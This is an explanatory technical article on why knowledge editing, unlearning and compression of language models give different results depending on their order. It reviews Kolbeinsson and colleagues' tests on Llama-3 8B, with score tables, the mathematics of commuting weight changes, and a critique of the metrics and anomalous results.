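# Why model editing, unlearning and compression interact: possible mechanisms for non-commuting changes to neural network weights

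## What the three interventions do to weights, and what commuting means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, store what it has learned. Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers often modify the trained model instead. They may correct an outdated fact (knowledge editing), remove knowledge they do not want the model to have (unlearning), or shrink the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware (compression). Each of these is an intervention, a procedure that changes a trained model's weights to alter one targeted property.

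One model often needs several interventions. A company might correct a fact in a model before or after compressing it for phones, and the two orders can produce different models. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, and ran each pair of methods in both orders. Their main test model was Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The ten methods they combined are described below.

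### Weights, layers and gradient steps

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal layout. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer updates. In the notation of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, layer l computes

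hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here a is the output of the attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In many models, Llama among them, the MLP reads the state after attention has added to it, but that makes no difference to what follows. The MLP has the form

m = W_out σ(W_in γ(h))

The function γ rescales the hidden state, and the matrix W_in turns the rescaled state into a longer list of numbers, called neurons. The function σ is then applied to each neuron separately, and W_out turns the result into an addition to the hidden state. The attention part has four other weight matrices. Because each layer's input includes the outputs of earlier layers, changing an early matrix alters the input of every later one.

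Most training works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. One step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. The gradient depends on the current weights. A procedure that starts from weights which another intervention has already changed will therefore usually take different steps.

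### Editing: fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT

Suppose we want a model to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" instead of "basketball", an example from Meng and colleagues. Fine-tuning does this with gradient steps that raise the probability of "baseball".

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also uses gradient steps but restricts the shape of the change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W₀. After training, one can add BA to W₀ to get a single matrix, W = W₀ + BA, and the finished model has the same size and speed as the original. A variant, *BaLoRA* (2026),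 keeps this merging step.

MEMIT calculates most of its change directly instead of training its way there. It treats W_out as a memory. The vector that reaches W_out for a given fact is the key, and the vector that the matrix returns is the value (attention has keys and values too, which are something else). The method first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name, that would make the model give the new answer. No weight has moved at this point. It then changes W_out in each of several middle layers by

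Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − W₀K₁

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of M₁ are the values they should return, so R is the gap between those values and the ones the matrix returns now. C₀ summarizes the keys that the layer already handles, estimated from a sample of inputs, and it limits the change in directions that existing facts use heavily. For example, with one new key k, and C₀ equal to a number c times the identity matrix, the edit closes a fraction ‖k‖²/(c + ‖k‖²) of the gap. A large c therefore protects old associations but leaves the new one only partly written.

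MEMIT edits layers from the bottom up. If it edits layers 4 to 8, it aims to close a fifth of the gap at layer 4, a quarter of what remains at layer 5, and so on until layer 8, where it aims to close all that remains. It collects the keys again after each layer because, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, an edit to one MLP changes the input to every higher MLP. Both K₁ and R therefore depend on the model's weights when MEMIT starts.

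### Unlearning: gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU

Unlearning methods use a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and most also use a retain set, the data on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

Gradient ascent needs only the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for language models by flipping the sign of the usual training objective, so that each step makes the target text less likely. Nothing in that objective preserves the model's other behavior. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to Llama-3 8B, they measured infinite perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

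Gradient difference adds the missing protection by minimizing −L_forget + αL_retain, where α sets the weight of the retain-set loss. Kolbeinsson and colleagues take the method from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on 200 invented authors who could not have appeared in any model's training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tests a version called gradient ascent plus a retain loss. The value of α matters a good deal because the forget term can easily outweigh the retain term. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that they had to set α high, but their text gives its value as 400 and their table of settings gives 40.

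RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets a model's hidden states instead of its output words. As *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it, RMU takes a forget set and a retain set and applies its loss directly to the hidden states. Training pushes the hidden states for forget-set text away from their usual values, while the retain term limits damage elsewhere. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that RMU updates only certain parameters within a short window of MLP layers, which keeps its compute needs low.

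### Compression: pruning and quantization

Pruning sets selected weights to zero, and a mask records which weights stay. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes the pruned matrix as W + ΔW, so pruning changes a layer's output on input x by ΔWx. Pruning methods differ in how they keep that change small.

The oldest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of the input feature it multiplies, measured on calibration data (a small sample of text run through the model). For example, if a weight of 0.5 has an input with norm 10 and a weight of 2 has an input with norm 1, the oldest rule removes the first, while Wanda scores them 5 and 2 and removes the second. Wanda compares weights within a row, removes the lowest-scoring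 share, and leaves the rest unchanged. *Thanos* (2025) stresses this last point in contrasting Wanda with methods that adjust the remaining weights. SparseGPT, one such method, treats pruning as a regression problem for each layer and looks for a sparse matrix whose outputs on the calibration data stay close to the original outputs.

Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds them to a small set of allowed values. Four bits per weight allow 16 values, and the distance between neighboring values is the quantization step. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column in a fixed order. AWQ is based on the observation that a small fraction of weights matters far more than the rest. It identifies these weights by the size of the activations they multiply, rather than by their own size, in order to reduce the rounding error on them.

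Most compression formats do not allow direct changes to the weights, so when Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed a model first, they decompressed it, edited it or ran unlearning on it, and then compressed it again with the same method. Their "compress first" order therefore includes two rounds of compression, while the other order includes one.

Their settings for Llama-3 8B also fix which weights each method could touch:

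| Method | Where it changes weights | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Attention and MLP modules in layers 4–8, final normalization, output head | 25 steps |
| LoRA | Query and value matrices of attention | Rank 8, 70 steps |
| MEMIT | MLP output matrices in layers 4–8 | 50 facts per batch |
| Gradient ascent | Last 16 layers | 50 training samples |
| Gradient difference | Last 16 layers | 50 training samples, plus a retain set |
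| RMU | Layer 3 | 250 batches |
| Wanda, SparseGPT | Linear layers | 25% to 75% of weights removed |
| GPTQ, AWQ | Linear layers | 2 to 8 bits, down from 16 |

### How researchers score the results

For editing, Kolbeinsson and colleagues used zsRE, a set of factual questions, and averaged results over ten batches of 50 edits. Edit success measures whether the model gives the new answer. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answer tokens that belong to the target with the share of target tokens that appear in the answer. If the target has three tokens and the model produces two of them and nothing else, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the score is 0.8. Edit generalization is the same score averaged over ten rephrasings of each question. Used alone, MEMIT scored 0.89 for success and 0.85 for generalization, while LoRA scored 1.0 and 0.71, so a model can score perfectly on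 the original wording and still do much worse on rephrasings. Strict edit locality measures performance on unrelated facts. The unedited model scores only 0.04 on it, so the score can barely fall even if an edit does damage.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested unlearning on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, but not the most dangerous material itself. The model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest score. Successful unlearning should lower accuracy to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Kolbeinsson and colleagues averaged the scores on the biology and cybersecurity parts, which have 3,260 questions in total. Llama-3 8B scored 58% before any change, 46% after gradient ascent, 29% after RMU and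 26% after gradient difference.

A badly damaged model also scores at chance level on WMDP. Llama-3 8B scored 25% after GPTQ compressed it to 2 bits, with no unlearning. Researchers therefore report WMDP alongside MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge that also has four options per question. The 2-bit model scored 24% on MMLU, compared with 62% for the original and 57% after RMU. The pairing is still standard. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports WMDP accuracy, where lower is better, and MMLU accuracy, where higher is better.

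### Commuting in the weights and commuting in behavior

Write A(θ) for the weights that intervention A produces from weights θ. Two interventions commute in the weights if

B(A(θ)) = A(B(θ))

with every number equal. They commute in behavior if the two resulting models act the same, which in the strict sense means the same output for every input and in practice means the same score on a chosen test. The claim always concerns particular settings, data and random seeds, and a particular starting model. The formal conditions come later, in the section on the mathematics.

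If two interventions commute in the weights, they also commute in behavior, but the converse is false. For example, exchanging two rows of W_in and the matching two columns of W_out swaps two neurons in an MLP. This can change many individual weights, but the MLP still computes the same function, because σ treats every neuron alike and multiplying by W_out sums over the neurons, in any order. Two models can also differ by a ΔW that has no effect on behavior because ΔWx = 0 for every input x that occurs. Similarly, doubling B and halving A in a LoRA adapter changes every nonzero number in both factors but leaves the product BA the same, so comparisons should use the merged matrix rather than the two factors.

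Test scores are even coarser, since two models can each answer 60% of a test correctly but get different questions right. A WMDP score depends only on which of four answer letters the model ranks highest for each question, so a large internal change may not affect it. Equal scores in both orders are therefore weak evidence that the two models are the same, though a developer may not need to know more than the scores.

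Noise can make the order of two interventions appear to matter when it doesn't. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report standard errors of up to 0.04 for their editing results, and their repeated unlearning runs varied by about half a percentage point. A 0.01 difference in editing score between two orders may therefore be noise.

### Interference is a separate matter

Interference occurs when one intervention makes another less successful. It is easy to confuse with a failure to commute, but either can occur without the other.

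Two interventions can commute and still interfere with each other. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 0. An edit adds 3 and succeeds if w ends at 2 or more. An unlearning step subtracts 3 and succeeds if w ends at −2 or less. Each works alone, but applying both in either order returns w to 0, so both fail.

If we replace the unlearning step with a crude form of pruning that sets w to zero, the order determines which intervention is undone. Pruning after the edit leaves w at 0 and erases the edit. If the edit comes second, w ends at 3, so the edit remains but the pruning has no effect.

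Experiments on real models show something close to the first case. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured an edit success of 0.99 when they edited by fine-tuning alone. When they also applied gradient ascent, edit success fell to 0.0 if the edit came first and 0.07 if it came second. The interference is nearly complete and the order barely matters, as one would expect from an unlearning method that leaves the model unable to predict ordinary text. Order did matter when they edited with LoRA instead, with an edit success of 0.0 if the edit came first and 1.0 if it came second.

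Kolbeinsson and colleagues use a separate metric for each of these properties. Order sensitivity is the absolute difference between the scores of the two orders:

|score(A then B) − score(B then A)|

Order-free error is one minus the score of the better order:

1 − max(score(A then B), score(B then A))

Order sensitivity and order-free error can also cover a range of compression levels. Order sensitivity is then the area between the two curves on a graph, and order-free error is the area above the higher curve. The figures in the main tables are for single settings, either 25% of weights removed or 4 bits per weight.

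The printed formula for order-free error has a minimum where the one given here has a maximum. The minimum looks like a mistake, because the authors describe the metric in words as the area above the maximum, and the values in their tables fit that description. For example, fine-tuning combined with 4-bit GPTQ gives an edit success of 0.79 in one order and 0.44 in the other. The table lists an order-free error of 0.21, which is 1 − 0.79, whereas a minimum would have given 0.56. The listed order sensitivity for the same pair is 0.36, which matches the difference of 0.35 to within rounding.

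The WMDP "error" has to be read differently because a lower score on that test is better. The tables list the lower of the two orders' accuracies. RMU with Wanda scores 29% in one order and 32% in the other, so its listed error is 0.29. The best realistic value in that column is about 0.25, not zero.

Order-free error doesn't measure interference alone either, because it includes errors the model made before the second intervention. Unmodified Llama-3 8B scores 0.62 on MMLU, an error of 0.38, so a listed error of 0.40 after editing and compression is a loss of only 0.02. Isolating interference requires comparing each order with the intervention applied alone. For fine-tuning and 4-bit GPTQ, the score drops from 0.99 to 0.79 in the better order and 0.44 in the worse, losses of 0.20 and 0.55.

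Order sensitivity can mislead when read by itself. At 2 bits, fine-tuning and GPTQ give an edit success of 0.0 in both orders, so order sensitivity is a perfect zero even though the edit has failed completely.

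## How much the order matters in tested models

Kolbeinsson and colleagues presented 417 compositions at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Their three editors, three unlearning methods and four compression methods make only 33 pairs across categories, but the researchers ran each pair in both orders and, where compression was involved, at several bit widths or sparsities (the share of weights removed). An earlier version of the paper counted 310 compositions.

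### "Compress first" means compressing twice

Write C for compression, E for an edit and θ for the original weights. The edit-first model is C(E(θ)). Because Kolbeinsson and colleagues recompress after a later edit, the compression-first model is not E(C(θ)) but

C(E(C(θ)))

Both models therefore end with the same two steps, an edit and then a compression. They differ only in whether the edit acted on the original weights or on weights compression had already changed. A high compression-first score means an edit to a compressed model survives another round of the same compression. The paper does not report results for E(C(θ)), so neither these tests nor those of compression with unlearning compare the two orders with each step applied only once. The paper's code, hartvigsen-group's *Intervention Composability Evaluation Harness* (2024), has the same design and uses modified copies of two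 quantization libraries so that it can quantize a model more than once.

Compressing a model twice may not be equivalent to compressing it once. Quantization discards information when it rounds the weights, so decompressing the model doesn't restore the original weights. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this loss as one reason to quantize last.

One round of 4-bit GPTQ raised Llama-3 8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.54 to 9.97, or to about 13 when fine-tuning, MEMIT or RMU came first. When the same three interventions came between two rounds of GPTQ, perplexity was only about 6.4. Unexpectedly, the models compressed twice predicted the text better than those compressed once. Rounding to 3 bits, which is coarser, also gave a lower perplexity (8.6) than rounding once to 4 bits. Something seems to have gone wrong in the single 4-bit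 round, at least for this text, and that may explain some of the order effects for 4-bit GPTQ. Compressing twice with no intervention in between would help to show how much, but the published tables don't include that control.

### Editing combined with compression

The table gives edit success on Llama-3 8B. In each cell the edit-first score comes before the compression-first score.

| Compression | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
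|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, 25% removed | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| SparseGPT, 35% | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.76 |
| SparseGPT, 45% | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| SparseGPT, 55% | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.17 / 0.55 |
| Wanda, 25% | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.95 |
| Wanda, 45% | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 0.74 |
| Wanda, 55% | 0.31 / 0.80 | 0.32 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.68 |
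| GPTQ, 8 bits | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 / 0.44 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.58 / 0.21 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 0.27 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.01 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.46 / 1.00 |

The pattern is clearest when edits made by fine-tuning are combined with pruning. As SparseGPT raises sparsity from 25% to 55%, edit success falls from 0.96 to 0.33 when the edit comes first, but hardly changes when compression comes first. At 55% sparsity, both models score 0.44 on MMLU, the same as a pruned model with no edit, so the edit-first model has lost more of its new facts without losing more general ability. On rephrased questions, the edit-first model scores 0.26 and the compression-first model 0.66, so the advantage of compressing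 first extends beyond the exact wording of the edit. At 65% sparsity, the gap in edit success is larger (0.12 for edit-first, 0.89 for compression-first), but MMLU is only about 0.30 and the model is of little use in either order.

LoRA edits follow a similar pattern, but at 55% sparsity MEMIT does badly in both orders. *Composing Knowledge and Compression Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that preceded the main study, concluded that compression makes models harder to edit. At this sparsity that is true for MEMIT, whose success falls from 0.89 on the original model to 0.37 on the pruned one, but fine-tuning still reaches 0.95.

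At 3 bits, all three editors do better when the edit comes before GPTQ quantization but after AWQ quantization, so the number of bits can't explain the difference between the two methods. The same contrast is clear at 4 bits for fine-tuning and LoRA but not for MEMIT. At 8 bits, the order makes no difference for fine-tuning or LoRA with either method.

These scores probably overstate how well the edits would work in real use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the standard way of scoring edits with a more realistic one. On zsRE, the question set used here, MEMIT's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.69 on one model and from 0.87 to 0.71 on another. Nobody seems to have measured order gaps under the more realistic scoring, so the gaps could be larger or smaller there.

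### Unlearning combined with compression

Unlearning, by contrast, tends to work better when compression comes last. When gradient difference came before SparseGPT at 25% sparsity, the model scored 0.27 on WMDP, close to random guessing. When gradient difference came between two rounds of SparseGPT, the model scored 0.50, not far below the original 0.58.

This gap of 0.23 is not part of a smooth trend. At 35% sparsity the two WMDP scores are nearly equal, at 0.28 and 0.29, but the compression-first model has an MMLU score of 0.25 and a perplexity of 2,712, so its low WMDP score reflects general damage rather than successful unlearning. Its perplexity exceeds 10¹⁸ at 45% sparsity, then falls to 9.35 at 55%. Gradient difference seems to produce very different models from one sparsity level to the next, so we can learn little from the gap at a single level.

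Gradient difference is also erratic when compression comes afterwards. Rounding to 8 bits with GPTQ leaves the original model's MMLU score at 0.62, but the score of the model unlearned with gradient difference fell from 0.52 to 0.35, and its perplexity rose from 4.48 to more than 200. The 8-bit AWQ version also scored 0.35. Yet with a quarter of its weights pruned, a much larger change, the unlearned model scored 0.58, higher than before compression. The published numbers fit two possible explanations. Gradient difference may leave the model so fragile that tiny rounding errors ruin it, or the results may come from separate unlearning runs that turned out differently.

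The trend is steadier with Wanda. When gradient difference came first, WMDP accuracy rose from 0.26 before pruning to 0.35 at 25% sparsity, 0.38 at 35% and 0.46 at 45%. Wanda alone scores 0.50 at 45% sparsity, so the unlearned model has almost as much of the hazardous knowledge after pruning as one that was never unlearned. Compressing first also gives 0.50 at that sparsity. The order effect is small there because unlearning fails in both orders.

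RMU shows smaller gaps that nearly all point the same way:

| Compression | WMDP, RMU first | WMDP, compression first | WMDP, compression alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 25% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Wanda, 35% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Wanda, 45% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Wanda, 55% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SparseGPT, 45% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

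With Wanda at 55% sparsity, compressing first and then applying RMU gives the same score as compression alone, so RMU had no measurable effect. Better unlearning often came with slightly lower general ability. At 45% sparsity, for example, MMLU is 0.48 when RMU comes first and 0.52 when Wanda does. Some of the gap between the two orders may therefore come from RMU changing the original model more than it changes a pruned one.

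### Editing combined with unlearning

Neither editing nor unlearning requires recompression, so these pairs are a true comparison of A(B(θ)) with B(A(θ)). Each cell of this table again gives the score for editing first, then the score for editing second.

| Pair | Edit success | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, gradient difference | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| MEMIT, gradient difference | 0.53 / 0.93 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.58 |
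| LoRA, gradient difference | 0.44 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning, RMU | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
| MEMIT, RMU | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| LoRA, RMU | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.56 |

Gradient difference removes about 40% to 70% of the success of earlier edits, whichever editor made them. At least some of this loss is general damage to the model. Perplexity was above 10³¹ when gradient difference followed fine-tuning and above 10¹³ when it followed MEMIT, and a model in that state will have lost much more than 50 edited facts. General collapse is a poor explanation for the LoRA result, however, because perplexity rose only from 19 to 29 while edit success fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

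When LoRA editing instead followed gradient difference unlearning, WMDP accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The edits were ordinary zsRE facts with no intended connection to biology or cybersecurity, but they restored most of what unlearning had suppressed. With this pair, whichever intervention comes last succeeds and undoes much of the other. This result contradicts Kolbeinsson and colleagues' own conclusion that, gradient ascent aside, editing does not disrupt the model's ability to forget.

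RMU has almost no effect on edits in either order. This was still true for MEMIT edits when both methods were set to change the same layers.

### The MEMIT and Wanda gap

In the main results, MEMIT combined with Wanda at 25% sparsity has an edit success of 0.70 when the edit comes first and 0.95 when pruning comes first. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report the order sensitivity as 0.24 and use it to show that two orders with the same MMLU score can differ greatly on editing. But there are several reasons to doubt that this gap is a real property of the two methods.

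The gap nearly disappears with heavier pruning. At 35% sparsity, editing first scores 0.85 and pruning first scores 0.86. At 45%, the scores are 0.75 and 0.72. The edit-first score is higher at 35% sparsity than at 25%, even though removing more weights should damage MEMIT edits at least as much. With SparseGPT at 25% sparsity, the gap is only 0.04.

The gap is also small or absent in the other models tested. It is 0.00 on Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.01 on Yi 1.5 9B Chat, two open models of similar size. On Llama-3 8B Instruct, the version of the same model that Meta trained further to follow instructions, the score is 0.94 when editing comes first and 0.99 when compression comes first.

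A longer sequence gives a further reason for doubt. MEMIT followed by Wanda scores 70%, but MEMIT, then Wanda, then RMU scores 99.5%. RMU trains the model to lose hazardous knowledge, so there is no obvious reason for it to repair unrelated facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) does describe edits that failed at first and began to work after fine-tuning, for example because fine-tuning had erased a conflicting edit. But here RMU would have to repair nearly all the failed edits and raise the score well above the 89% that MEMIT gets alone. It seems more likely that the two runs already differed before RMU started.

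There is no sign of this in the reported standard errors. The gap of 0.24 has a standard error of 0.03, so it is eight standard errors wide. But the standard errors are calculated from the variation among the ten batches of edits, so they don't reflect a problem that affects every batch in a run. A few bad batches would have produced a larger standard error. If two batches had scored 0 and the other eight had scored 0.89, the average would be 0.71, close to the reported score, but its standard error would be 0.12, four times the reported figure. If the reported error is correct, something lowered the scores across most of the batches, perhaps a setting or a change in the code between runs.

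### How large a gap has to be

Near-lossless compression gives a rough measure of the noise in editing scores. Rounding to 8 bits with AWQ leaves the original model's MMLU and perplexity unchanged to two decimals, so it should barely affect an edit. But MEMIT's success is 0.89 alone, 0.94 when 8-bit AWQ follows it, and 0.98 when AWQ is applied both before and after it. With RMU, which changes a different kind of knowledge, it is 0.96 or 0.97. These additions probably don't all improve MEMIT, so differences of up to about 0.1 between its scores may be noise, even though the standard errors are only 0.01 to 0.03.

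Fine-tuning and LoRA are steadier, scoring between 0.99 and 1.00 with 8-bit compression in either order, although scores this close to the maximum have little room to vary. Noise of this kind would not easily explain a gap of 0.3 for either editor.

In the unlearning results of Kolbeinsson and colleagues, repeated runs barely differ, but small changes to the starting weights can change the outcome a great deal. Llama-3 8B has the same WMDP, MMLU and perplexity scores, to two decimals, after 8-bit GPTQ as after 8-bit AWQ. Gradient ascent then lowers WMDP to 0.45 in the GPTQ version and to 0.28 in the AWQ version, both measured after the final recompression. After AWQ at 4, 5 and 6 bits, the final WMDP scores are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, so the order gap is largest at 6 bits, where compression has very little effect.

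This is still technically an order effect, because compressing first changed the outcome. But another tiny change to the weights might have changed it just as much, and then the cause would be gradient ascent's instability more than anything particular to compression. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar for ordinary training. Its models, some trained on fixed examples and others on a teacher model's feedback, had matched accuracy but responded very differently to later reinforcement learning.

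### Other models and longer sequences

The tests on other models leave out most of the pairs with large gaps. For Mistral and Yi, Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested only one method of each type (MEMIT, AWQ, Wanda and RMU), and they could not find settings that made RMU work on Yi. Apart from MEMIT with Wanda on Llama, the only large order gap in edit success was 0.11, for MEMIT with AWQ on Mistral, compared with 0.01 for the same pair on both Llama and Yi. No gap in MEMIT's edit success appeared clearly on more than one model. The WMDP gap for RMU with Wanda was 0.03 on Llama-3 8B, 0.05 on the Instruct version and 0.00 on Mistral.

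Fine-tuning and LoRA were also tested with Wanda on a smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B. Fine-tuning had an edit success of 0.90 when it came before pruning and 1.00 when it came after, while LoRA had 0.98 and 1.00. On rephrased questions, however, fine-tuning did better when it came first, scoring 0.75 against 0.65. The 8B scores reported beside these come from 25% sparsity, where the order gaps for fine-tuning and LoRA are still small. The paper reports no tests on a second model at 45% or 55% sparsity, where the 8B gaps are much larger.

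They also ran MEMIT, Wanda at 25% sparsity and RMU in all six possible sequences:

| Sequence | Edit success, base | Edit success, Instruct | WMDP, base | WMDP, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 99.2% | 86.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 95.9% | 99.1% | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 99.5% | 94.6% | 27.6% | 27.0% |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 99.5% | 91.5% | 28.0% | 27.4% |
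| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 93.0% | 86.0% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 94.7% | 74.8% | 28.2% | 26.3% |

The authors recommend compressing early, unlearning next and editing last, based on these results. The evidence for this is thin. On the base model, that sequence has slightly lower edit success than the two sequences that begin with MEMIT, and on the Instruct model it ranks fourth of six. It also has a higher WMDP score than every sequence that doesn't begin with Wanda, so it would be one of the worst choices for someone who mainly wants to remove hazardous knowledge.

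Starting with Wanda gives the weakest unlearning on both models, which agrees with the results for RMU and Wanda as a pair. But the sequence MEMIT, Wanda, RMU also prunes before it unlearns, and its WMDP scores are among the lowest. Either editing first prevents the weak unlearning, or pruning before unlearning doesn't fully explain it.

One row may contain an error. For Wanda followed by MEMIT on the Instruct model, the reported edit success is 99.10% and generalization is 84.77%. The same two figures are reported after adding RMU, although the MMLU score falls from 61.47% to 59.09%. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

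### Later studies

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the editing and unlearning tests in both orders. The closest recent work, *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026), covers only compression. It combined pruning with quantization in both orders on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the stronger of the two compressions should come later. On Llama 3 8B, this held for combinations of three pruning and four quantization methods. Some quantizers first rotate the weights, which mixes them together and makes them easier to round. Pruning after such a rotation drastically reduced performance.

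*Commutator Memory* (2026) compares the two orders of a pair of ordinary training updates, keeping the data and the total amount of training the same. The order still contributes a component to the weights, and swapping the updates flips that component's sign. This makes it more plausible that order can matter without compression, as in the tests of editing with unlearning, but it doesn't confirm the size of any gap in those tests.

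Other studies test a single order, so they can show interference but not order sensitivity:

- *RA$^2$* (2026) introduces an unlearning method and finds that WMDP and MMLU scores stay close to their earlier values after rounding to 8 bits or to NF4, a 4-bit format. This resembles the result for RMU followed by quantization. For gradient-based methods, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, report that compression restores up to 0.05 of accuracy.
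- *CACHE-UK* (2026) edits 4-bit models for use in finance. Standard methods reached a test success of only 12% to 22%, and the new method reached 28%. MEMIT scored 0.92 on Llama-3 8B after 4-bit AWQ, but the models, data and scoring all differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.
- *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reverses 82% of MEMIT edits by removing 4.5% of the weights in one edited layer, chosen for that purpose. Wanda removed a quarter of the weights and left most MEMIT edits working even in the disputed run, so the choice of weights clearly matters more than their number.

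### The order effects that need explaining

An effect is worth explaining if it is well above the noise and has the same direction at neighboring settings or with related methods. Four groups of results on Llama-3 8B meet this standard, some more clearly than others.

Pruning a model after a fine-tuning or LoRA edit damages the edit much more than pruning the model beforehand does. At sparsities from 45% to 65%, pruning first is better in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.28 and 0.77. This is the study's strongest evidence that order matters. An explanation also has to account for the much smaller gaps with MEMIT at the same sparsities.

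GPTQ and AWQ also work better in opposite orders, which needs explaining. At 3 bits, the direction of the difference is the same for all three editors, and at 4 bits, the gaps between orders for fine-tuning and LoRA with GPTQ are 0.35 and 0.37. The strange perplexities make the size of those 4-bit gaps uncertain, but they don't explain why AWQ works better in the other order.

RMU removes less knowledge from a model that Wanda or low-bit GPTQ has already compressed. The gaps are mostly below 0.1, and the main exception is 4-bit GPTQ, at 0.18. They are larger than the variation between repeated runs, but gradient ascent is sensitive to its starting weights, which is a reason to be cautious about RMU as well.

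Finally, gradient difference destroys many earlier edits, but edits made after it can still succeed. For all three editors, edit success is higher when editing comes second, by 0.40 to 0.67. In a related effect, LoRA can bring back the unlearned knowledge, though only one pair shows this. Because gradient difference sometimes ruins the whole model, an explanation has to separate the loss of the edited facts from the loss of everything else.

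## When two weight changes commute: the mathematics

Whether two interventions commute depends largely on whether they calculate their changes from the current weights. If each always adds the same numbers to the weights, the order doesn't matter. But all ten methods that Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined use the current weights, so applying one can alter the change that the next one makes.

### Fixed changes and task arithmetic

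Suppose a developer calculates two changes, δ_A and δ_B, from the original weights θ and stores them. Adding both gives

θ + δ_A + δ_B = θ + δ_B + δ_A

apart from tiny errors in the computer's arithmetic.

In task arithmetic, developers fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each task and subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. The difference is called a task vector, τ = θ* − θ, where θ* are the fine-tuned weights and θ are the original weights. Adding several task vectors to the original model should teach it all the tasks. Subtracting one should make the model worse at that task, which is a simple form of unlearning.

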